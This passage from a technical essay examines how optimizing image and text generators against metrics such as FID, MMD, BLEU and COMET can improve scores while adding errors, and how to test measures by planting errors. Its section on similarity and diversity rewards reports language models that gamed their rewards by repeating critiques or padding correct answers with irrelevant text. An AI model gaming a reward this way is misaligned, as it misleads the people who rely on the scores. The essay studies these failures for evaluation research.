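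An error can also improve the score. Suppose a model's answers all score 0.2, slightly in favor of the law, and the reference mean is 0. The squared difference between the means is 0.04. If the model replaces one answer in six with a fierce attack on the law, scored −1, its mean becomes (5/6) × 0.2 − 1/6 = 0 and the squared difference falls to zero. Training only to lower this distance is enough to produce the failure. The Muse images described earlier, whose FID improved after random damage, contain an error of this kind.

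A developer can cause either failure without using the measure as a training loss. Choosing the checkpoint, sampling settings or model design with the lowest score also optimizes the measure. So does selecting images after generation, which is how Kynkäänniemi and colleagues lowered FID without changing the generator. Suppose a team scores 20 checkpoints, and each score is the sum of the checkpoint's true quality and an unrelated error in the measure. If the two have equal variance and follow independent normal distributions, on average only half of the best-scoring checkpoint's apparent advantage over the average checkpoint is real.

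In *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation*, Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers have optimized FID indirectly in this way for nearly a decade. They trained generators to optimize it directly.

### Making the Fréchet distance trainable

The Fréchet distance has a usable gradient, but estimating it reliably takes many images. Evaluators usually compute FID from 50,000 images. A training batch may contain 1,024, which is too few, and calculating gradients through 50,000 images at every step would take far too much compute.

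Yang and colleagues solve this by estimating the distance from many images but computing gradients only through the current batch. One version stores the features of recent images in a queue and treats them as constants. The other stores only a running average m of the features and a running average M of their products:

m ← 0.999m + 0.001m_batch,

M ← 0.999M + 0.001M_batch.

The covariance is M − mmᵀ. The training loss is the distance between these statistics and those of the real images, which the researchers compute once in advance. The generator therefore receives no real images during this stage.

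The method can also combine several encoders. Raw Fréchet distances differ by orders of magnitude between encoders, so the loss divides each one by its own current value, treated as a constant. A 1% reduction in distance then counts about equally for every encoder.

Yang and colleagues start from generators that others have already trained. Their main test case is pMF-B, a small model that produces an ImageNet picture in a single pass through its network. Another paper, *Beyond Token-Level Cross-Entropy* (2026), has since applied the same loss to generators that build an image token by token.

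### The six-encoder ratio FDr6

The 50,000 real photographs in ImageNet's validation set have an FID of 1.68 when compared with the training set. Several recent generators have a lower FID, so by this measure their images are more realistic than the validation photographs, even though people can easily tell them apart from real ones.

To get a broader measure, Yang and colleagues divide each encoder's distance by the distance for real validation images:

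FDr = FD(generated images, training set) / FD(validation images, training set).

FDr6 averages this ratio over six encoders, so the validation images score exactly 1. The encoders are Inception, CLIP, DINOv2, ConvNeXt, MAE and SigLIP. MAE learned to fill in hidden parts of images, and SigLIP learned to match images with captions.

FDr6 still compares only means and covariances. Encoders with large ratios also have the most influence on its average. For pMF-B before the additional training, SigLIP and CLIP, both trained with captions, account for two thirds of the total. Yang and colleagues present FDr6 as an improvement on FID, not as a substitute for human judgment.

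The size of the queue gave an early sign that the two measures can disagree. In these runs, pMF-B trained on Inception features alone:

| Source of the statistics | FID | FDr6 |
|---|---|---|
| No additional training | 3.31 | 13.70 |
| Current batch only | 3.84 | 17.06 |
| Queue of 5,000 images | 1.05 | 11.89 |
| Queue of 50,000 images | 0.89 | 10.91 |
| Queue of 500,000 images | 1.22 | 17.67 |
| Running average | 0.81 | 10.81 |

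With the longest queue, FID fell from 3.31 to 1.22, so a developer who watched only FID would have seen a 63% improvement. But FDr6 rose from 13.70 to 17.67, and the ratio for CLIP rose from 23.30 to 33.92.

Yang and colleagues blame old features in the queue, which no longer represent what the generator produces. But age alone can't explain the result, because the mean age of the features is about 240 batches in the longest queue and about 1,000 in the running average, which had no such problem.

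### Training on one encoder and testing on others

Yang and colleagues then trained pMF-B with different encoders and tested each version with all six encoders. The columns for individual encoders show FDr, except for Inception, where they show FID. Dividing FID by 1.68 gives the Inception ratio.

| Encoder used in training | FID | ConvNeXt | DINOv2 | MAE | SigLIP | CLIP | FDr6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
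| Real validation images | 1.68 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| No additional training | 3.31 | 1.93 | 10.13 | 13.81 | 31.03 | 23.30 | 13.70 |
| Inception | 0.81 | 1.26 | 7.52 | 8.51 | 26.02 | 21.07 | 10.81 |
| ConvNeXt | 1.64 | 0.34 | 4.93 | 7.48 | 17.38 | 19.66 | 8.46 |
| DINOv2 | 4.89 | 2.14 | 2.11 | 10.88 | 16.92 | 15.83 | 8.47 |
| MAE | 6.42 | 1.92 | 5.30 | 1.11 | 14.44 | 13.19 | 6.63 |
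| SigLIP | 7.71 | 2.69 | 4.27 | 9.09 | 3.61 | 10.84 | 5.85 |
| SigLIP, Inception and MAE | 0.94 | 0.85 | 4.65 | 2.36 | 6.94 | 9.81 | 4.20 |

Training on Inception features lowered FID to 0.81, less than half the score of real photographs, but FDr6 was still 10.81. The images looked better and scored better on all five other encoders. However, their average ratio fell by only 20%, compared with 76% for Inception.

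Training on SigLIP raised FID from 3.31 to 7.71 but lowered FDr6 from 13.70 to 5.85. Part of that drop follows from SigLIP being one of the six encoders in FDr6. But the CLIP ratio also fell by more than half, and no model in the table used CLIP in training. According to Yang and colleagues, the models trained on newer encoders produced objects with better structure than the model with the lowest FID. A developer who selected models by FID would have rejected them.

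Yang and colleagues note that training a generator with Inception or ConvNeXt, which are convolutional networks, tends to improve FID, while training with the three transformers (DINOv2, MAE and SigLIP) improves the broader measure more. The table doesn't show whether architecture is the reason, because the version of ConvNeXt they used had also learned to predict ImageNet classes. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues found earlier that selecting images to lower FID mostly improves scores computed with networks trained that way.

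In a stress test, Yang and colleagues raised the learning rate to 100 times its usual value and optimized Inception-based scores, including the Inception Score, which is high when Inception classifies each image confidently and the images cover many classes. The Inception Score reached 660, against 232 for real photographs, and FID fell to 2.09. But the generated images had obvious defects and unnatural colors, and FDr6 rose to 50.66.

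### Comparing one-step and multi-step models

Yang and colleagues also trained JiT, a generator that normally refines an image over 50 steps, to produce it in one. Their comparisons usually list the original JiT with all its steps beside trained versions that take only one. Here are the results for JiT-L, the middle of three sizes:

| Version of JiT-L | Network evaluations per image | FID | FDr6 |
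|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 50 steps | 200 | 2.59 | 10.73 |
| Original, one step | 1 | 291.59 | 214.75 |
| Trained on Inception | 1 | 0.77 | 12.86 |
| Trained on SigLIP, Inception and MAE | 1 | 0.85 | 3.29 |

Training on Inception greatly improved FDr6 relative to the one-step original. FDr6 is worse in the third row than in the first, but those rows also differ in the number of steps, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of training. The two trained versions are directly comparable because both use one step. The one with the slightly better FID has an FDr6 nearly four times as high.

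### What people preferred

To check the scores, Yang and colleagues collected 2,929 votes from 17 people. For each vote, a person saw two grids of nine images from the same ImageNet class, without being told their source, and chose the one that looked more faithful. For all three families of generators, people preferred the trained version to the original, even though the original JiT used many more steps.

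Human raters also preferred real photographs to the images from every generator. The strongest generator, the largest pMF model, has an FID of 0.77, and its ratios for ConvNeXt and MAE are also below 1. By all three measures, its images are closer to the training set than real photographs are. Its CLIP ratio is 5.77, which is more consistent with the raters' preference.

Every trained model that people voted on had been trained on SigLIP, Inception and MAE together, so the votes show that this combination improves images. The study did not compare the model trained on SigLIP alone, which had an FID of 7.71, with the one trained on Inception, so it is still unknown whether people would prefer it.

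### A better encoder and a characteristic kernel

In *Representation Distribution Matching for One-Step Visual Generation* (2026), Feng, Li and colleagues replaced both Inception and the Fréchet distance. They trained a generator to lower the MMD between DINOv2 embeddings of generated and real images, using a Gaussian kernel. They then tested it with a sliced Wasserstein distance on the same embeddings, scaled so that real validation images score 1.

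The score fell from 1.81 to 1.01, practically the level of real photographs. Some pictures, such as one of a lizard, became hard to tell from photographs, but a typewriter still had an implausible arrangement of keys. The distance between generated and real images in DINOv2's embedding space was almost zero, and this distance is zero only when the two distributions of embeddings are identical. A better statistic on the same embeddings would therefore probably not have helped much.

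Feng and colleagues therefore trained on ten encoders at once, giving the most weight to those on which the generated images were furthest from real ones, and kept four other encoders out of training. They started from the largest pMF model already trained by Yang and colleagues. The average score improved from 2.08 to 1.20 on the ten training encoders and about half as much, from 1.98 to 1.54, on the other four.

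Even that may overstate how general the gain is. Two of the four test encoders, DINOv2 and the first SigLIP, are earlier versions of networks used in training. The test encoder least similar to the training networks is part of an image compressor, and its score did not improve (1.35 before and 1.36 after).

Adding kernels does not guarantee a characteristic kernel, though Feng and colleagues describe their combined kernel as one. The sum compares each encoder's embeddings separately, just as the kernel in the earlier quiz example compared confidence and correctness separately. The measure is therefore zero whenever the real and generated distributions match for each of the ten encoders, even if the model gets the relationships between the encoders' embeddings wrong.

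Comparing images without their prompts can miss mismatches between the two. A picture of a red cube and a blue ball may fit the overall collection even if the user asked for a blue cube and a red ball. Feng and colleagues trained a text-to-image model in two ways, comparing either the images alone or each image together with its prompt against the reference. On a test of whether pictures contain what the prompt requested, the first version scored 0.801 and the second 0.826. The gap was widest for giving each object its correct color, where they scored 0.608 and 0.708.

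### Visible noise that lowers FID

The experiments so far show errors that survive training. Gao, Zhou and colleagues showed more directly in *AdvFD* (August 2026) that optimization can add errors. (They are not the Gao and colleagues who audited model services.) They froze the pMF-B generator and learned one noise pattern to add to all of its images, solely to lower FID. FID fell from 3.31 to 2.56, although the noise was clearly visible as fine-grained damage.

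The generator was fixed, so the improvement in FID came entirely from the noise. Most random noise would presumably have raised FID, but the optimizer found a pattern that moved the statistics of the Inception features closer to those of real photographs while making every picture worse.

Gao and colleagues also tracked JiT-B, the smallest JiT model, during training against Inception features. Between training steps 50,000 and 75,000, its Inception ratio improved by 29.4% and its CLIP ratio worsened by 8.5%. Both measurements come from the same one-step model, so a change in the number of generation steps cannot explain the difference. This result alone does not show whether training added errors that improved the Inception score or failed to prevent errors that the Inception features did not detect.

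### Training the encoder against the generator

AdvFD, short for Adversarial Fréchet Distance, keeps the three fixed encoders of Yang and colleagues and adds a fourth network that changes during training. The additional network starts as a copy of Inception. Training then alternates between two kinds of update:

1. With the additional network held fixed, the generator learns to reduce the Fréchet distances on the three fixed encoders plus a weighted distance on the additional network.
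2. With the generator held fixed, the additional network learns to increase its own Fréchet distance between real and generated images.

The generator trains continuously, and the additional network updates after every second generator step. This setup resembles a GAN, but a GAN's second network gives each image a single score, while this one produces a list of features for the Fréchet distance to compare.

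A learned feature can reveal a difference that a fixed one misses. In the earlier formality example, one distribution puts half its mass on −1 and half on +1, and the other is the standard normal. The Fréchet distance on x is zero. If the network learns to output the absolute value of x instead, the means are 1 and about 0.80, so the distance is positive and the generator incurs a penalty for keeping its two-point distribution.

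### Why the learned features need whitening

The additional network can increase the squared Fréchet distance without finding any new difference between real and generated images. If it multiplies all its features by c, the squared distance is multiplied by c². Suppose a feature has a standard deviation of 1 in both collections and the means differ by 0.5. The squared distance is 0.25, but after multiplying the feature by 10 it is 25.

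Whitening removes this option. Let ψ(x) be the features of an image, and let m and Σ be the mean and covariance of these features over real images. AdvFD computes the distance on

z = (ψ(x) − m)Σ^(−1/2).

After whitening, the features of the real images each have mean 0 and variance 1, and are uncorrelated with one another. In the example, whitening divides the enlarged feature by its new standard deviation of 10, which brings the squared distance back to 0.25. Gao and colleagues prove that exact whitening cancels every invertible linear change to the features, not just a change of scale.

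In practice the cancellation is approximate, because AdvFD adds a small constant to the covariance so that the inverse always exists, and it estimates the real statistics with a running average that lags slightly behind the network. Whitening also gives large weight to features that barely vary among real images. A shift of 0.1 in a feature with a standard deviation of 0.1 counts as much as a shift of 1 in a feature with a standard deviation of 1.

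Gao and colleagues tested each part of the method on JiT-B. They also report FDr3, the average ratio for ConvNeXt, DINOv2 and CLIP, the three encoders in FDr6 that they did not use in training.

| Training objective | FID | FDr6 | FDr3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three fixed encoders | 1.00 | 5.53 | 8.45 |
| Three fixed encoders, longer training | 1.71 | 7.70 | 8.63 |
| With a second copy of Inception, kept fixed | 1.62 | 11.02 | 8.71 |
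| With a learned network, no whitening | 10.69 | 58.50 | 40.54 |
| With a learned network and whitening | 0.79 | 3.92 | 6.03 |

Without whitening, the learned features grew by several orders of magnitude and the images degraded severely. Neither a longer run nor another fixed network helped (second and third rows), which rules out two simpler explanations for the gain. The longer run also made FID itself worse, so FID was not improving at the expense of other encoders.

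### Gains and open questions

The benefit of AdvFD depended strongly on the generator:

| Generator | FID, fixed encoders | FID, AdvFD | FDr3, fixed encoders | FDr3, AdvFD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JiT-B | 1.00 | 0.79 | 8.45 | 6.03 |
| JiT-L | 0.77 | 0.73 | 5.46 | 3.20 |
| JiT-H | 0.75 | 0.72 | 4.44 | 2.93 |
| pMF-L | 0.78 | 0.77 | 2.72 | 2.57 |
| pMF-H | 0.77 | 0.74 | 2.69 | 2.50 |

FDr3 fell by 29% to 41% for the three JiT models, which had to learn to generate images in one step, and by 6% and 7% for the two pMF models, which already did so. All five models still have an FDr3 at least 2.5 times that of real photographs, although their FIDs are far below the photographs' 1.68.

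The learned network worked best when it started from Inception, the encoder whose weaknesses the noise experiment exposed. Starting from Inception gave an FDr3 of 6.03, compared with 7.40 from SigLIP and 7.42 from MAE. Gao and colleagues conclude that keeping any encoder fixed is the problem. Their comparison favors Inception, though, because they could update all of its weights but had only enough memory to train small additions to the other two.

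The results also depend on the weight given to the learned distance. Gao and colleagues tried four weights for JiT-B, and 0.10 gave the best FDr6 and FDr3. Doubling the weight to 0.20 lost nearly all of the gain in FDr6. They used 0.10 in the main JiT experiments, so the FDr3 scores reported for JiT-B come from the weight that gave the best FDr3. FDr3 was not used to compute the gradients, but choosing a weight with the best FDr3 is a mild form of the selection described earlier.

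Gao and colleagues show sample images with cleaner textures and fewer defects, but did not ask people to compare larger random samples. Their scores are all Fréchet distances, so they would not detect a loss of variety that preserves means and covariances in all six encoders. They also tested only ImageNet images at 256 by 256 pixels and left text-to-image and video models to future work.

A network that changes during training also does not guarantee that the generator ends with the right distribution. It can penalize only the differences it currently represents, so an error it detected earlier might return after its features change. The fixed encoders would prevent this only for errors they can detect.

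## Training and decoding text against a fixed measure

Text consists of separate tokens, so developers usually can't follow gradients through it as they could in the image experiments. Instead, they use the measure as a reward. The model writes several texts, the measure scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more probable.

### Energy-based fine-tuning

Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues (2026), in *Matching Features, Not Tokens*, train a language model until its completions have the same average features as real ones. For a prompt c and a completion y, let φ(c, y) be the features of the two joined together. Their method, energy-based fine-tuning, minimizes

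L = E_c ‖E φ(c, ŷ) − E φ(c, y)‖²,

where ŷ comes from the model and y from the reference text. This is the squared MMD with a linear kernel, computed separately for each prompt and then averaged.

A frozen copy of the model, made before training starts, processes the prompt and completion, and its internal states at the last token become the features. Jelassi and colleagues take these states from layers a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the network, scale each to length one and join them into one list.

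The training data contain only one real completion for each prompt. Using its features in place of the average adds a constant to the loss, which doesn't affect training. The model writes n completions, usually four of eight tokens each, and completion j receives the reward

rⱼ = 2φ(c, ŷⱼ)ᵀφ(c, y) − [2/(n−1)] Σ φ(c, ŷⱼ)ᵀφ(c, ŷᵢ),

where the sum runs over the other completions. The first term rewards similarity to the real completion. The second, the diversity term, penalizes similarity to the model's other completions.

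Jelassi and colleagues add γ times the next-token cross-entropy, the standard training loss, which averages the negative log probability the model gives each real token. Both losses are lowest when the model matches the reference exactly, but cross-entropy has no other minimum, so in principle adding it removes any difference that the features can't detect. In the coding experiments, γ mainly affected speed. Validation cross-entropy fell to about 0.21 with γ = 0.1 and 0.25 with γ = 0, and accuracy hardly changed.

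Cross-entropy mattered more when the researchers weakened the diversity term to favor similarity to the real text. With γ = 0, cross-entropy rose during this training. They report that the feature loss generally fell faster in these runs than with the full diversity term, although on coding questions it rose when they removed that term. A developer who watched only the feature loss could therefore have missed that the model was moving away from the reference text.

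### Whether the features are rich enough

The feature loss recovers the true distribution only if different distributions always have different average features. Jelassi and colleagues state this condition and hypothesize that their features nearly meet it because they use thousands of them.

Two different distributions over completions can have the same average features, and so be at distance zero. Suppose there are N possible completions and d features. Keeping every average feature the same imposes d equations on the changes to the N probabilities, and keeping the total probability at one imposes another. If N is larger than d + 1, some nonzero set of changes satisfies all the equations. If the reference probabilities are all positive, adding a small enough multiple of those changes to them gives a different distribution at distance zero.

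The model used for coding has a vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens, so there are more one-token completions than features. With eight tokens there are about 10⁴¹ completions. Nikolaou and colleagues prove that different texts almost surely have different embeddings, but a linear kernel compares only the averages of those embeddings, which can match even when the distributions of texts differ.

The condition does hold for a prompt with only one possible completion, if no other text has the same features. Each block of features has length one, and averaging different vectors of length one always gives a shorter vector, so a model can match the reference only by always giving that completion. The loss is therefore more reliable for a question with one right answer than for a story.

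The reward used in the main experiments also differs from the loss above. Jelassi and colleagues whiten the features for each prompt, using the model's own four completions to estimate how the features vary. They prove that if the distinct feature vectors are linearly independent, whitening makes the diversity term zero for any completion whose features differ from those of the other three. This condition almost always holds in their setting, so the term penalizes exact copies but not close paraphrases. Whitening still helped considerably in practice.

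### Results outside the training features

The counting argument shows that undetectable differences exist, but it doesn't show that training produces them. The main results for coding questions compare energy-based fine-tuning with ordinary next-token training and with reinforcement learning that rewards programs for passing unit tests. The last two columns show the share of benchmark problems solved.

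| Training | Cross-entropy | Feature loss | One attempt | Any of 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.338 | 0.361 | 48.4% | 71.5% |
| Next-token | 0.289 | 0.315 | 48.3% | 72.8% |
| Energy-based | 0.207 | 0.258 | 54.8% | 77.1% |
| Unit tests | 0.774 | 0.442 | 53.5% | 75.2% |

(Even a perfect model would have a feature loss above zero here, because the estimate uses one real completion per prompt.)

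Cross-entropy and unit test results both improved, and neither uses the features that training optimized, so the improvement isn't limited to those features. The main comparison doesn't include a distance computed with another embedding, the check that Yang and colleagues used for images. One pass through the coding data took about 36 hours with this method, compared with half an hour for next-token training.

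Better output did not always come with a lower feature loss. On raw code without instructions, energy-based and next-token training had almost the same feature loss (0.320 and 0.321) and cross-entropy (0.499 and 0.501), but the model solved 54.8% of problems with energy-based training and 50.4% with next-token training. In translation, next-token training raised the feature loss from 0.637 to 0.690 while the translations improved.

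The translation experiments also included a model trained to maximize BLEU, which counts the words and phrases that a translation shares with a human one. The model had already had some next-token training, and training on BLEU raised the score of its most probable translations from 0.158 to 0.195. But when the model wrote 16 translations of each sentence, the score of the best one fell from 0.279 to 0.269. Jelassi and colleagues attribute the decline to a loss of variety, which BLEU can't penalize because it scores one translation at a time.

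### Characteristic kernels as rewards

*Representation-Space MMD for Diffusion Language Models* (Drobyshevskiy, Sudakov and colleagues, 2026) replaces the linear kernel with a Gaussian one. Diffusion language models start from noise or blanks and refine many tokens at once. The paper compares the features of individual tokens in generated and real text, again using a frozen copy of the model.

With web text as the reference, they measured the generated text's perplexity, which is how surprising it was to GPT-2 Large. Repetitive text can also score well, so they compared models whose output had the same variety of words as real text. Perplexity was 17% to 21% lower than for IDLM, an earlier method. In a 16-billion-parameter model, accuracy on two coding benchmarks rose from 83.5% to 85.9% and from 79.2% to 83.0%.

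They also tested the kernel separately. For the version that fills in blanks, a Gaussian kernel on each text's average features did better on web text than a linear kernel on the same features, and comparing individual tokens did better still. The advantage was smaller for some of the other models. Drobyshevskiy and colleagues note that matching the distribution of token features may not determine the distribution of whole texts, even with a characteristic kernel.

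Rewarding only similarity to the reference made the fill-in models worse and caused models that work with continuous embeddings to collapse. A small example shows why. Suppose the reference answers "yes" 60% of the time and "no" 40%, and the kernel is 1 for identical answers and 0 otherwise. "Yes" has an average similarity of 0.6 to the reference and "no" has 0.4, so a model rewarded only for similarity should always say "yes". Under MMD, if the model says "yes" with probability p, training minimizes

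p² + (1 − p)² − 2[0.6p + 0.4(1 − p)],

and the minimum is at p = 0.6.

In *Sample What You Say*, Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) trained a model with this kernel to draw from distributions described in the prompt, such as a biased coin. Their algorithm raises the probability of responses that score above their group's average, so giving the whole group one score would teach the model nothing. They therefore reward each response separately, by twice the difference between the target probability of its outcome and that outcome's share among the other responses. For a coin that should land heads 0.5% of the time, the model's probability of heads fell from 67.8% to 4.1%, which is still about eight times the target.

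This kernel is characteristic for the outcomes, but a parser first reduces each response to its outcome, so the kernel cannot detect a change in any other part of the text. *MaD-RL* (Kulkarni, Vepuri and colleagues, 2026) proposes rewards for matching the distribution of any chosen category, such as an attribute of synthetic data. These rewards likewise cannot detect a change that leaves each response's category the same.

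### Choosing the translation that a metric prefers

As with images, a developer can optimize a measure by selecting outputs instead of training the model. In minimum Bayes risk decoding, a translation system generates a set of candidates and keeps the one with the highest average similarity to the others. Like the similarity-only reward above, this method favors typical outputs.

In *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Amrhein and Sennrich (2022) used the method to look for flaws in COMET, a neural metric that predicts human ratings of a translation. They translated between English and German, generating 100 candidates for each sentence. The translations selected using COMET often contained wrong numbers and names, even when most of the candidates had them right. In one case, the selected translation said a musician left a band in 1980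 instead of 1970.

A manual check found errors in 4.4% of numbers in translations chosen with BLEU, 7.2% in those chosen with the 2020 version of COMET, and 16.6% in those chosen with a 2021 version. To find out why, Amrhein and Sennrich altered correct translations and measured the change in the 2020 version's score. Altering a number lowered the score by 0.037 on average, while altering an ordinary noun lowered it by 0.232. Two correct human translations of the same sentence typically differed by 0.111, so a slightly higher-scoring wording could easily outweigh an incorrect number.

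Retraining COMET on about 61,000 additional examples containing deliberate errors helped, but the translations selected with it still rendered numbers less accurately than those selected with BLEU, in both translation directions. These versions of COMET are old, so the error rates may not apply to current metrics.

### One metric that both selects and judges

A metric will overrate translations that it was used to choose. Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) call this metric interference in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*. They generated 20 Chinese translations of each English sentence and used different metrics to choose among them. BLEURT and MetricX are neural metrics, while chrF counts shared sequences of characters. Lower scores are better for MetricX, and higher scores are better for the other two.

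| Translation chosen by | chrF | COMET | BLEURT | MetricX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable next tokens | 43.23 | 87.22 | 72.89 | 1.40 |
| COMET | 39.75 | 88.38 | 72.55 | 1.30 |
| BLEURT | 38.91 | 87.06 | 74.33 | 1.29 |

Selecting translations with COMET produced the highest COMET score but slightly lowered the BLEURT score, and selecting with BLEURT did the reverse. MetricX scores improved in both cases, so the translations may be better, although neural metrics often share training data and biases. The drop in chrF doesn't prove that the translations got worse, because a good translation can use different words from the reference.

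Comparing individual translations gives stronger evidence of interference. Selecting translations with COMET raised their COMET scores by almost 2 points on average, even where chrF had not changed. Pombal and colleagues found a similar distortion relative to human ratings. Selecting with BLEURT also inflated COMET scores relative to chrF, though less strongly, so a held-out measure gives limited protection against this distortion if it closely resembles the one used for selection. The same problem occurred with language models used as judges. Selecting with the judge Prometheus raised the average Prometheus rating from 3.54 to 4.06, while COMET fell from 81.58 to 80.78.

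To correct a metric's inflated scores, Pombal and colleagues learned to predict them from several other metrics, using translations from systems that had not been optimized for that metric. The predicted scores ranked translations and systems more accurately than the original metric for most language pairs.

All of these metrics score single outputs, so the error rates don't apply to MMD or MAUVE. But as with images, optimizing for either measure can still introduce errors that it barely penalizes, and related measures may miss the same errors.

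### Similarity and diversity rewards

Some developers now use embedding similarity as a reward for language models. *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax* (2026) uses the cosine similarity between an output and a reference text, so a paraphrase can receive as much reward as the original wording. Outputs with a similarity below a threshold receive no reward. *Shaping Explanations* (2025) adjusts the similarity because explanations tend to have similar embeddings regardless of their content.

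Embeddings can miss factual changes, so *Reinforced Curriculum Pre-Alignment for Domain-Adaptive VLMs* (2026) combines embedding similarity with two other checks. One tests whether the answer and the reference contradict each other, and the other compares the names and other entities they mention.

A model can also earn similarity rewards by repeating itself. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a model that learned to write critiques like those of human reviewers. When the reward was the share of human points that the model covered, it wrote far too many critiques. A reward that also penalized unmatched critiques worked at first, but after longer training the model repeated the same critiques. The researchers then told the grader to check for repetition. *Semantic Consistency Policy Optimization for Reinforcement Learning of LLM Agents* (2026) prevents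 a similar problem by giving credit for each step of a successful example only once.

Diversity rewards have the opposite weakness, because a model can earn them by adding irrelevant text. In *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (2025), a model trained on math problems learned to give the correct answer and then add random content. When the researchers multiplied the diversity reward by the similarity between the response and the prompt, the model added content superficially related to the question. The problem didn't occur with a reward model that judged the whole response. *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (2025) limits the diversity reward and gives it only to correct answers, but a model might still earn it by adding irrelevant text after a correct answer.

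These examples involve scores for single responses or small groups of responses. Nobody appears to have published an experiment that trains a language model on MAUVE or an embedding-based MMD and then counts the errors those measures are known to miss, such as wrong numbers and reversed instructions. Jelassi and colleagues give one relevant example, a translation of a sentence saying that no more rooms are available. The model trained with energy-based fine-tuning kept the negation and the model trained on BLEU lost it, but one sentence can't show how often such errors occur.

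### Comparison with a KL penalty

Reinforcement learning often includes a penalty for moving away from a reference model, as *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (2025) describes. The penalty is β times KL(Q‖P), the Kullback–Leibler divergence introduced earlier with MAUVE, where Q is now the model in training and P is the reference model. Calculating it doesn't require an embedding, because each model's log probability for a text is the sum of its log probabilities for the tokens. If P is instead the distribution of human text, its probabilities are not available, but the model's cross-entropy on human text equals KL(P‖Q) plus a constant.

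The KL divergence between two distributions is zero only if they are identical, so it can detect any difference. In the earlier example, where a model gives only two of four equally common kinds of answer, MMD with cosine similarity is zero. But if the model keeps everything else the same, KL(Q‖P) is log 2, or about 0.69.

The penalty doesn't depend on what a difference means, so it can be larger for a shift between synonyms than for a tenfold increase in dangerous advice. Suppose the reference uses "thus" and "therefore" equally often, and the new model uses them 60% and 40% of the time. The divergence is about 0.020. If dangerous advice instead rises from 0.1% of answers to 1%, the divergence is about 0.014.

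A strong enough reward can also overcome the penalty. Return to the model that earns one point for an extreme answer about a proposed law, but suppose that 2% of the reference answers are already extreme. The best solution multiplies the reference probability of each answer by exp(reward/β) and rescales the results to add up to one. The share of extreme answers is then

0.02e^(1/β) / (0.98 + 0.02e^(1/β)),

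which is about 5% for β = 1 and 99.8% for β = 0.1. A penalty on the mean allowed 100% extreme answers at any strength, whereas a stronger KL penalty does reduce them.

A developer can combine a KL penalty with a feature distance. Jelassi and colleagues prove that the best distribution then has the form

Q(y|c) ∝ P(y|c) exp(−χᵀφ(c, y)),

where χ is a list of weights that depends on the prompt. If two completions have the same features, the exponential factor is the same for both, so the ratio of their probabilities stays as it was in the reference model. The KL penalty thus prevents arbitrary changes that the features can't detect, but it also preserves any errors of that kind in the reference model. Jelassi and colleagues left this penalty out of their experiments.

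## Testing a measure with planted errors and combining it with others

Before relying on a measure, an evaluator can learn which errors it misses by adding known errors to good outputs and checking whether the score gets worse. Tianxing He and colleagues tested MAUVE this way. A fuller test also shows how common each error must be for the measure to detect it in a sample of the planned size.

### Planting errors at rising rates

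The evaluator first lists the errors that would matter in the model's intended use, with the highest acceptable rate for each. The list should include errors that are visible only across multiple outputs, such as a loss of variety.

The evaluator then needs to know what scores chance alone produces. Splitting the reference at random into two halves and measuring the distance between them gives one such score, and many random splits give a range. The score that only 5% of the splits exceed can serve as the alarm threshold. Each half should be as large as the planned samples, because chance scores can depend heavily on sample size. In *What FID Hides*, two sets of real images had an FID of 24.3 with 2,000 images each and 1.99 with 25,000. In the same paper, a planted error that split the image features into two clusters without changing their mean or covariance gave FIDs of 24.5 and 2.00 at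 those sizes, practically the same as for real images.

Next, the evaluator plants an error in one half at rising rates, such as 1%, 5%, 20% and 100% of the outputs, and repeats the comparison with many splits. The evaluator then records the lowest rate at which the measure flags a difference in at least 80% of the splits. With 100 splits, an estimate of 80% has a standard error of 4 percentage points.

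Within each repetition, outputs damaged at one rate should stay damaged at all higher rates. *M3-Score* uses this nested design when removing images from a generated set, because drawing a new subset at each level would mix the effect of removal with chance variation. It also warns that removing samples can move some scores in the wrong direction. Nearest-neighbor measures set their neighborhood size from the samples, so a smaller sample changes the measure. Replacing outputs instead of deleting them keeps the sample size constant.

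Planting an error at several rates can expose a score that improves as the error gets worse. *What FID Hides* reduced the variety in the features of 200 images by a small or a large amount. FID was worse for the larger reduction in only 27% of comparisons, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

The result also depends on how the evaluator plants an error. *Position* (Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar, 2025) tested 12 metrics that estimate either how realistic generated data are or how much of the reference they cover. In one test, nine of ten clusters disappeared from the generated data, either one at a time or by fading together. Improved recall, which estimates the share of reference samples that lie near a generated one, passed when the clusters disappeared one at a time but failed when they faded together. *CADMA* (2026) found a similar weakness by gradually moving samples from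 six of seven clusters into the seventh. Several recall metrics still gave high scores after most of the samples had moved.

A planted error should change only one thing. If a language model inserts wrong numbers into texts, it may also alter their style. The evaluator can check for this by having the same model rewrite the texts without adding errors, and scoring the rewrites too.

Such rewrites and changes in formatting belong on a second list, of harmless changes that the measure should not detect. With enough data a measure may detect even these, so this requirement applies only at the planned sample size.

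Räisä and colleagues set exact criteria for passing each check and had a program apply them. Every metric failed many checks, and none could reliably detect a large difference in one variable among many identical ones. *GICDM* (2026) reran the checks on newer coverage metrics, and all of them still failed the check for whether scores settle by 1,000 samples. These checks use simple artificial data, which real outputs don't resemble. Räisä and colleagues reply that simple data isolate one property at a time, and that a metric that fails in simple settings is unlikely to work in complex ones. But a measure that passes every check may still miss an error that nobody planted.

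### An invented example

Suppose a company wants to compare 1,000 answers from a new medical chatbot with 1,000 from its current one. It considers three MMD measures. The first counts the words in the answers, the second applies a Gaussian kernel to embeddings of the answers, and the third applies the same kernel to embeddings of each question together with its answer.

All the numbers in this table are invented. For each error, the second column shows the error rate the company needs to detect, and the last three show the lowest rate each measure detects. "Never" means the measure misses the error even at a rate of 100%.

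| Planted change | Required | Word counts | Answer embeddings | Question-and-answer embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same stock opening | 10% | 5% | 20% | 20% |
| Missing articles | 20% | 10% | Never | Never |
| Answers exchanged between questions | 5% | Never | Never | 10% |
| Doses exchanged between answers | 1% | Never | Never | Never |
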